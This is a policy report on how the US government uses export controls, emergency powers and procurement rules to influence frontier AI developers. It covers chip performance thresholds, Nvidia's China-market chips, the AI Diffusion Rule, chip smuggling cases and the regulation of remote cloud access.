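# Export controls and legal compulsion as levers of state power over frontier AI developers

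## What powers does a government have over a private AI developer?

Export controls are laws that require people to get the state's permission before they send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or share them with foreigners at home. Legal compulsion is a broader term for state orders that make a company supply, change, disclose or withdraw something. Governments have long used both on makers of weapons, encryption software and satellites, and now use them, or threaten to, on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Very little of the American law involved mentions such models. Officials have mostly relied on statutes that Congress wrote with manufacturing and shipping in mind, and much of the legal argument is about how far those statutes apply to AI.

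### From chips to customers

A frontier model begins as a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a program runs text and other data through the function, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce that error. The developer repeats this on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, then trains the model further on examples and feedback that shape how it responds to requests. The resulting numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file. As Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, anyone with the file and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Copying the file costs almost nothing.

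A developer can publish a model's weights, which makes the model open-weight, or keep them on its own or rented servers and sell API access. With API access, a customer's program sends a request over the internet, and the provider runs the model on those servers and sends back an answer, so the customer never holds the weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says this creates a difficulty for export law because customers abroad can use the capability without the technology leaving the country.

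An AI developer depends on people outside the company at every stage. Training requires chips, which a few firms design and even fewer can manufacture, and data centres, which often belong to cloud providers. It also requires researchers, many of them foreign nationals. The developer must then recover its costs from customers, many of whom live abroad and some of whom are government agencies. A state can therefore stop a chip maker from shipping, set conditions for the cloud provider, treat a conversation with a foreign engineer as an export, cut off foreign customers, or drop the developer as a government supplier.

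*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) names three points at which a licensing scheme could hold back a model: training, the release of weights and API access. All three are part of the developer's own operations. A government can also act earlier, on the supply of chips, and so affect a developer without dealing with it directly.

### How an export control works

An export control requires a licence to send a particular item to a particular destination or recipient, and sets a penalty for sending it without one. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises controls on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department runs a separate regime for arms.

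According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover all items in the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and some foreign goods that contain American parts or were made with American technology. An item can be "subject to the EAR" without needing an export licence. When a licence is needed, it is usually because of the Commerce Control List, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* puts at more than 3,000 items. Items that are covered but not listed are labelled EAR99 and can normally be exported without a licence.

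Published information and software generally fall outside the regulations, an exception that matters for open-weight models. However, BIS added the weights of some advanced closed models to the list in January 2025. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

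The recipient can matter more than the item. CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics* distinguishes controls on items, end users and end uses. The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, a public list of organisations that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasonably believes to be involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy. BIS adds names under its rule *License requirements that apply to entities*, and each entry states which items need a licence, often every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The German engineering company Exyte paid $1.5 million in January 2026 over the transfer within China of flowmeters, pressure transmitters and similar EAR99 goods to a listed chip maker, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). For most purposes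 a listing is a ban, because applying for a licence seldom helps. BIS granted only 16 new licences for listed companies between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*.

End-use controls can restrict even ordinary goods if the recipient may put them to dangerous use. An exporter who knows that a product will help make chemical or biological weapons needs a licence for it, whatever the product or destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* adds that Americans may need a licence to "support" certain weapons or military-intelligence work, even if no controlled item is transferred.

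The deemed export rule matters a great deal for AI companies. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing or discussing the material can count as a release. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign persons. According to the University of Pittsburgh's compliance guidance, a foreign person in the United States may operate a controlled item without a licence, but may need one to receive the technology or source code behind it. A foreign engineer who works directly on the weights of a controlled model looks like a recipient of technology, while a customer who types questions into the model looks more like an operator. This was the weak point in the June 2026 directive, which required a licence before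 any foreign person could receive two of Anthropic's models.

The other device is the is-informed letter. BIS can use one to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a specified export because BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the item will be put to a forbidden use. BIS does this without first publishing a rule or taking public comment. A letter dated 26 August 2022 immediately barred Nvidia from shipping certain chips to China and Russia without a licence. The duty a letter creates is as binding as one in a published regulation, although HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls these letters an "informal tool", which is a fair description of the procedure.

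The maximum criminal penalty for violating export controls is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. Under the U.S. Code, it applies only to wilful violations. The maximum administrative penalty, which requires no criminal conviction, is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure dates from January 2025. Agencies normally raise it each year for inflation, but it still applies because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment after a government shutdown left agencies without the October 2025 price index, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026).

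For expensive hardware, the doubling rule sets the maximum fine. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for shipments to a listed Chinese company, which BIS described as the statutory maximum. According to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*, David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, nonetheless told a House subcommittee that the fines are too low to deter, and compared them with the $1.2 million per violation available under the arms export law. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that pending legislation could raise the fines.

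For a model sold by subscription, twice the price of a month's access is far less than the fixed sum, so the fixed sum would be the maximum penalty per violation. The total would depend on how BIS counted violations. If it counted each of a thousand foreign users as one violation, the maximum would be roughly $374 million. A denial order might hurt the company more than a fine. It bars a company from any part in transactions subject to the EAR and forbids others to join it in an export transaction. BIS can issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days without first hearing the company, and can renew it.

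### Five things a state can do

Export controls are only some of the powers a government has over a developer. The table sorts these powers by their effect on the company. It draws on ECRA and several other statutes, two of which give the president broad powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate dealings with foreign countries and nationals after declaring an emergency that originates wholly or in substantial part abroad. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and collect information from industry.

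| What the state does | Main US statute | What triggers it | Who decides | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies inputs, such as chips | ECRA, through the EAR | A listed item, a listed recipient or a forbidden end use | BIS | At once by letter; days to months by public rule |
| Forbids a release or sale | ECRA, through the EAR; IEEPA in an emergency | Risk of diversion to a forbidden use; for IEEPA, a declared emergency with a foreign source | BIS; the president under IEEPA | At once by letter; more slowly where an emergency order needs detailed rules |
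| Demands supply or alteration | DPA, Title I | A judgement that the order promotes the national defence | The president, who has delegated the power to six agencies | Once an agency places the order, which then outranks unrated work |
| Demands information | DPA, section 705; Federal Trade Commission Act, section 6(b) | A need for information to administer the DPA; a Commission study of an industry | The Commerce Department; the Commission | Usually weeks to months |
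| Excludes a company from public contracts | 10 U.S.C. 3252 for defence; 41 U.S.C. 4713 for agencies generally | A finding that an adversary could sabotage or subvert a system through the supplier | The defence secretary or a military service secretary; the head of another agency | No prior notice to the supplier under the defence statute; normally 30 days to respond under the general one |

Denying inputs and forbidding a release rest on the same statute, but they impose duties on different companies. Chip restrictions bind the seller, and a developer abroad is affected when the chips don't arrive. If BIS restricts a model, the developer itself must apply for the licence and bears the risk of prosecution. The government can also exclude a developer from contracts by declining to buy from it, which requires no licence, and a designation can extend the exclusion to products that other contractors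 use in government work. Alternatively, the government can write its terms into a contract from the start. The Institute for Law & AI expects courts to accept safety conditions in contracts, because courts require only a reasonably close link to economical and efficient purchasing. A company can avoid such terms by giving up federal money.

The powers also vary in how secure their legal basis is. Nobody seriously doubts that BIS may require a licence for an advanced chip bound for China. It is much less clear whether IEEPA covers the transfer of model weights, because the act exempts "informational materials" and no one has settled whether weights count. The DPA applies to the "national defense", which, in the definition quoted by the Mercatus Center, includes homeland security and emergency preparedness as well as military production. This broad definition helps an administration that wants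 to act, but it also makes a lawsuit more likely.

The Institute for Law & AI surveyed most of these powers in 2024, though not the two exclusion statutes in the last row, and concluded that existing law could not support a full system for licensing frontier models. Mark and Scher reach much the same view for a different reason. They argue that an approval scheme for models would need a new statute, because courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic importance. The government can still act against one company at a time, through an is-informed letter or a contract exclusion.

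### Orders, threats and requests

Officials have often influenced developers without formally using any of these powers. A government's message to a company can be an order, a threat or a request, depending on the legal consequences of ignoring it. Ignoring an order is itself a violation. Ignoring a threat is not, but an official has said that the government will use a legal power if the company refuses. Ignoring a request has no legal consequence, though the company may fear one.

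BIS's letters to companies range from warnings to binding requirements. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) describes several kinds. Some name a foreign party that is not on any public list and leave the exporter to look into the warning signs. An is-informed letter, by contrast, requires a licence. A company that confuses the two may give up lawful sales or commit a crime by exporting without a licence.

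Requests are harder to distinguish from threats. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that the president has no clear authority to force models through government vetting, and proposes that developers volunteer them for testing two or three weeks before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body to which the leading developers already give their models, would do the testing. One reason the paper gives companies for taking part is that a voluntary scheme is the most likely way to avoid a mandatory one. That is probably true, and it means that developers would be agreeing partly to avoid a law that has not been passed.

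The Center for American Progress argues that a developer which "voluntarily" limited a release in 2026 had certainly noticed what the government had just done to a competitor. Outsiders can't easily prove the developer's motive, but a threat is legally harder to challenge than an order. An order leaves a document whose basis the company can contest, whereas a company challenging a threat must first show that somebody made one.

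## How do chip export controls influence AI developers in other countries?

Tencent and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies that train large models, don't need an American licence to train a model in China, but they need chips. American firms design the best chips and supply much of the software and machinery for making them. BIS has restricted these firms' exports since October 2022, under rules that it has rewritten several times.

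### How American law applies to a factory in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. A chip that goes straight from Taiwan to Shanghai never crosses an American border. The foreign direct product rule deals with this by making certain foreign-made goods subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because of the technology used to produce them.

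The version for AI chips, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, requires a foreign factory to get an American licence when both the product and its destination meet certain conditions. The product must be an advanced chip, or a computer or component containing one, that appears on the Commerce Control List. It must also be the direct product of listed American technology or software, or come from a plant where some essential piece of equipment is itself a direct product of such technology, even if that equipment was made in Japan or the Netherlands. The destination condition is met if the seller knows that the product is going to a restricted country, or to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

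Almost no factory can make advanced chips without American tools or software, so the rule covers nearly all of them. A manufacturer that ignored it would risk losing access to those tools, which is a more immediate threat to a company in Taiwan than an American fine.

BIS developed this approach against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, BIS issued a version for Russia less than a day after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and extended the Huawei version to listed Chinese organisations in advanced computing the same year.

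The rule also limits China's ability to replace Nvidia, because a Chinese company that designs its own advanced AI chip can't simply have TSMC make it. In May 2025 BIS warned that even using certain Huawei Ascend AI chips risked violating American export law, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports. BIS probably reasoned that those chips had been made with American technology and without a licence.

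### The 2022 controls and the measurement of a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced chips, computers that contain them, and chipmaking equipment. A year later, BIS explained its concern more fully in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), saying that models trained on such chips could help China develop weapons and surveillance systems.

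Under the 2022 rule, exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip exceeded both a processing-speed score of 4,800 and a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The rule included the data-exchange limit because chips that train a model together must constantly pass results to one another.

Companies complained that they could calculate the speed score in more than one way. BIS replaced it in 2023 with total processing performance (TPP):

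**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. These operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, make up most of the arithmetic in training or running a model. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers. Many chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it uses shorter numbers.

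Nvidia's H100 can perform about 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,830. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) similarly equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s, or 16,000 each.

### Chips built to fit the rules

The 2022 rule applied only to chips above both limits, so Nvidia complied by slowing the connection between chips without changing their processing speed. The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections. The figures below come from Nvidia's specifications for the fastest version of each chip.

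| Chip | TPP | Connection to other chips (GB per second) | Position under the rules for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed in 2022, restricted by the 2023 revision |
| H100 | about 15,830 | 900 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,830 | 400 | Allowed in 2022, restricted by the 2023 revision |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Below the 2023 thresholds; restricted separately in 2025, then allowed |
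| H200 | about 15,830 | 900 | Restricted; case-by-case licensing from January 2026 |

Because of a flaw in the 2022 rule's thresholds, Chinese companies could lawfully buy chips with the full processing speed of an H100 for part of 2023. The flaw gave them about a year to stockpile chips, even though BIS had refused to delay the rule by six months, saying that Chinese buyers would use the time to stockpile equipment.

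The 2023 revision dropped the connection limit and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest category covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower category covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Without the density thresholds, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from a larger number of small, efficient chips.

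BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries from which chips might be passed on, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. BIS reaffirmed the headquarters rule on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is under 3.2, so it avoids both parts of the lower category. Nvidia restored the fast connection, because BIS no longer measured it, and gave the chip high memory bandwidth. The H20 was poor for training but useful for running finished models, where a chip often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. In December 2024, BIS also restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on, as described in Squire Patton Boggs' *The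 Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

### The Diffusion Rule's quotas

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exemptions for some buyers. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive unlimited quantities. BIS would presumptively deny licences for Macau and 23 arms-embargoed countries, including China. Each remaining country would get a default quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, which its government could double by making security commitments to Washington.

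The middle group included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. An exception for small orders allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) per year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Large American and allied data-centre operators could obtain a general authorisation, but they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and close allies, and could place no more than 7% in any other single country.

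For a developer in Warsaw, the quota would have meant competing for chips with every other importer in Poland. To avoid this, the developer would have needed certification by BIS. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a certified company could get more than six times its country's default quota, but it had to review its compliance programme and reconsider its business with arms-embargoed countries. Control over the supply of chips would therefore have given BIS a say in a Polish company's dealings with China.

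Industry objected strongly to the rule. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* quotes Ned Finkle of Nvidia as saying that it would restrict hardware already common in gaming computers and do nothing for American security. A trade group warned that foreign buyers would turn away from American technology. According to Kharon, the Trump administration abandoned the rule 48 hours before companies had to comply, so neither prediction was tested. The quotas show what BIS believed it could do under existing law, but not how developers would have responded.

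### From blocked sales to licensed sales, and back

The Trump administration restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025, then reversed the decision in July after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against it. In August the White House announced that Nvidia would receive licences in exchange for 15% of its H20 revenue from China, according to Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*. By then Beijing had its own objections, and China's internet regulator reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others not to buy a different Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. H20 sales came to only about $50 million in Nvidia's third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025).

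In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Under the rule, BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives two examples, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, which suggests that BIS chose the products it wanted to allow and then set the limit just above them.

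An exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders and that shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of those to American users. A laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its customers, and the application must list remote users connected with China and several other countries. The easier policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for shipments direct from Taiwan or to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia.

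Routing the chips through the United States also lets the US government tax them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* links the new policy to a 25% tariff on chips that enter the country before going on to China. But Beijing reportedly worried that chips routed this way might contain hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

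By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but none had received any, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). If they had all bought the maximum, the total would have been about 12 billion TPP, some 15 times the default quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given Poland or India.

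Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips by November, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, called Hopper, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The January licensing policy remains in place, but for now there is no trade under it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred.

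### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

Chinese developers can also obtain restricted chips through resellers that hide the real buyer, and estimates of this trade depend heavily on what the investigator counts. Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese documents, including procurement notices and construction contracts, and found plans and facilities worth over $3 billion that relied on restricted Nvidia processors. Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*, which reports the review, notes that the sum includes buildings and power supply. The figure therefore overstates the value of the chips in those projects. It could still be too low for China as a whole, because smugglers have little reason to disclose their purchases in public tenders.

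The largest known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. CBS News' *Timeline of a scandal* reports that its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. Culper Research, which profits when shares in companies it criticises fall, used shipment records to estimate that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported about $4 billion of products from a maker of Nvidia-based equipment between December 2024 and early 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. These figures are for purchases and don't show how many chips reached China.

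The affair became a political crisis in November 2026. The New York Times reported that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), Megaspeed's former managing director, and that American officials believed she was passing information to Beijing. China denied it, and the attorney general said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) says neither he nor Nvidia has been accused of illegal sales, although the Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed over possible smuggling. Megaspeed says it has complied with American law.

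For export policy, the more important dispute was inside the administration. According to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the State Department and the trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, and he accused the Commerce Department of thwarting them. If he is right, the government already had a quick way to stop the sales, but its officials couldn't agree to use it.

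It is also unclear whether the chips needed to go to China. Alice Huang and her husband reportedly offered Chinese investors a stake in a Southeast Asian data centre and named Alibaba as a customer. Shipping restricted chips on to China without a licence is a crime, but renting chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company was generally lawful until BIS restricted this on 16 November.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

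Sceptics of export controls can point to DeepSeek-R1, whose release in January 2025 surprised many American observers. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) say that Chinese firms used efficient methods to train R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large on chips that complied with the export rules. They conclude that limits on hardware don't reliably limit what a developer can build.

The example is weaker than it looks because DeepSeek reported using H800s, which complied only because of the gap in the 2022 thresholds and had the same processing speed as the chips BIS meant to keep from China. R1 is good evidence that the 2022 rule was badly designed, but much weaker evidence of how a developer would fare with nothing better than an H20.

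Later models may not have used permitted hardware at all. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a 2026 study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. American officials had already said this of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The patterns don't show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad. Either way, the finding is evidence against the idea that Chinese developers no longer need American hardware. So is the statement by Tencent's president, Martin Lau, that the November rule on rented chips "sets everyone back in China", which he made despite having commercial reasons to play down the damage.

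The best Chinese models are still some months behind the strongest public American ones. That gap is a poor measure of the controls' effect, because money, talent and data also affect it, and no one can observe how Chinese developers would have done with free access to chips. The evidence suggests that the controls have raised costs and forced developers into workarounds, but have not kept Chinese companies out of frontier research.

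The opposing argument is that, in the long run, Chinese companies that can't rely on Nvidia will buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, whose chips will improve with the extra revenue. Nvidia once held about 95% of China's advanced chip market, but CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that domestic firms will supply half of China's AI chips in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, this worry helped persuade officials to allow H200 sales, in the hope that they would slow China's push for independence.

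A rising domestic share is consistent with the argument, but the share would also rise if imports fell without any improvement in Chinese chips. Beijing's response to the H200 is more informative. When Washington offered a much better chip, the Chinese government held back most deliveries and encouraged companies to buy domestic chips. Export controls probably helped bring about that policy, but relaxing them did not reverse it. The evidence so far therefore counts against the case for selling H200s to keep China dependent.

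Whether Chinese suppliers can meet the demand depends on their access to chipmaking equipment. McGuire (2025), in testimony to Congress, called controls on this equipment the most decisive American advantage, because nobody can make advanced chips without American and allied tools, and China finds them unusually hard to copy. The controls have had gaps, including differences between American, Japanese and Dutch rules that let foreign suppliers sell tools American ones could not. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese firms bought $38 billion of advanced equipment in a year, and that the five largest suppliers' sales to China had risen 66% since 2022, according to GuruFocus' *U.S. Eyes New Chip Export Limits After $38 Billion China Sales Surge*. The committee's *Selling the Forges of the Future* recommended applying the foreign direct product rule to allied companies if their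 governments won't match American restrictions. If McGuire is right, much of the growth in Chinese chipmaking came from selling China the tools, and chip controls without matching equipment controls are the worst combination, because they create demand for Chinese chips and leave China able to make them.

### Safety and release practices

There is little evidence that chip controls have made AI developers more careful, which is a separate question from whether the controls have slowed them down. The January 2026 rule sets conditions on supply, customer screening and chip security, but none requires a Chinese buyer to test a model for dangerous abilities or to withhold one that fails. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have gone somewhat further by requiring foreign operators to meet security standards for storing the most advanced closed models.

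Chip export controls could make developers in other countries either more or less likely to release their models' weights. A developer with too few chips to serve many customers has a reason to publish its weights and let others run the model on their own hardware. But if it trained the model on banned chips, it also has a reason to withhold the weights, because they may contain evidence of that. Both motives are plausible, but nobody has shown that either has affected a particular release decision.

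Chip controls also do little about harmful systems that need few chips. Gupta and Reddie note that Ukraine's army runs small models on processors about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A developer of such a system could work with hardware far below any threshold BIS has set.

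## Can export controls reach chips that are rented through the cloud?

A company in Malaysia can install a thousand H100s in a data centre and rent them over the internet to a developer in Beijing. The developer uploads its data, trains a model on the chips and downloads the weights, getting full use of the hardware without receiving any of it. This fits awkwardly with export law, which "primarily addresses movement", as Villasenor (2016) writes in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing*. The chips moved only once, when they were lawfully shipped to Malaysia. For almost two decades BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export, but it changed its position in November 2026.

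### The three advisory opinions

An advisory opinion is a letter in which BIS explains how its regulations apply to facts that a company has described. In January 2009, BIS (2009) issued one to a company that had asked about selling computing capacity online. BIS reasoned that the service is not subject to the EAR because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. The provider therefore did not have to ask customers their nationality, and it was not the exporter of the data they produced. However, sending a customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions would be an export.

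BIS made two reservations. First, renting out computers is still a service, so Americans need a licence if they knowingly support certain weapons work by doing it. Second, some computers had left the United States under a licence exception called APP, which barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, in person or remotely. BIS said this condition still applied if the owner used such a computer to sell a service, unless cloud software spread the work over so many machines that nobody could tell which one a customer was using. So even in 2009 BIS believed it could attach conditions to a computer's export about who could later log in to it, which helps its case today.

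The second opinion, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" (listed under 11 January 2011 in BIS's *Advisory Opinions*), dealt with a cloud provider's foreign network administrators, who may be able to see controlled technology that a customer has stored. According to Nixon Peabody (2011), BIS concluded that the provider does not make a deemed export in such cases. The law firm complained that the opinions covered few situations and left the burden of compliance on the customer.

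The third, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), extended the reasoning from hardware to software. Customers of an online store ran programs on the seller's servers instead of downloading them. BIS did not consider this an export of software, because the user sends data and gets processed data back. Foreign government agencies could therefore use certain encryption programs on an American server without the licence they might have needed to download them. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this view "literalist" and pointed out that someone who runs Photoshop on a distant server uses it exactly as if it were on a local hard drive. That is true, but a regulation about sending things is hard to read any other way, and a government faces the same difficulty when it tries to treat API access to a model as an export.

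### Two attempts to change the law

The opinions mattered little to national security while the chips were freely for sale, but after October 2022 they became the basis of a large business. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had built about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide total at the start of 2024. Much of it, he said, was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

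The Biden administration began with a BIS proposal, on 29 January 2024, to make American cloud providers and their foreign resellers check customers' identities, much as banks do for new account holders. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers would also have to report any transaction that they knew could result in a foreign person training a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. A summary in the National Law Review adds that the Commerce Department could have barred particular foreign customers, or customers in particular countries, from American cloud services.

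BIS based the proposal on two executive orders, not on export control law, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). President Trump signed the first, Order 13984, in the last days of his first term to deal with a declared emergency over foreign cyberattacks. The second, Order 14110, was President Biden's general order on AI. Emergency powers apply to dealings with foreigners, whether or not an item changes hands, so BIS did not have to argue that renting was exporting.

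Industry disliked the proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that good security practices by providers would do more to prevent abuse than checking customers' identities. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed one of the proposal's two legal bases. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still lists the measure as proposed, not enacted.

Members of Congress have tried instead to amend the Export Control Reform Act. The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* (2024) in September 2024, but it did not become law. A new version, which the House debated in January 2026, would add "remote access" to the exports, reexports and in-country transfers covered throughout the act, including in its penalty provisions. According to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the term covers a foreign person's use of a controlled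 item over a network from another location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The sponsors thought existing law left a gap. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, said more narrowly that the laws do not "explicitly" cover it. A third member, Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the bill was about persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but its definition says only "a foreign person", so the secretary could have applied it to a customer in France. The definition also has no exception for chips or software inside the United States.

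The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) noted that cloud companies had built their compliance systems assuming that computing power is not an export. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had already introduced a companion bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 3519* (2025). Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee. Neither had become law as of 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes one first.

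### The November 2026 rule

BIS had already warned exporters in May 2025, without new legislation, about cloud companies that train models for Chinese customers. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that supplying such a company, wherever it was, raised a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use. An exporter that could rule out those uses could still supply the company.

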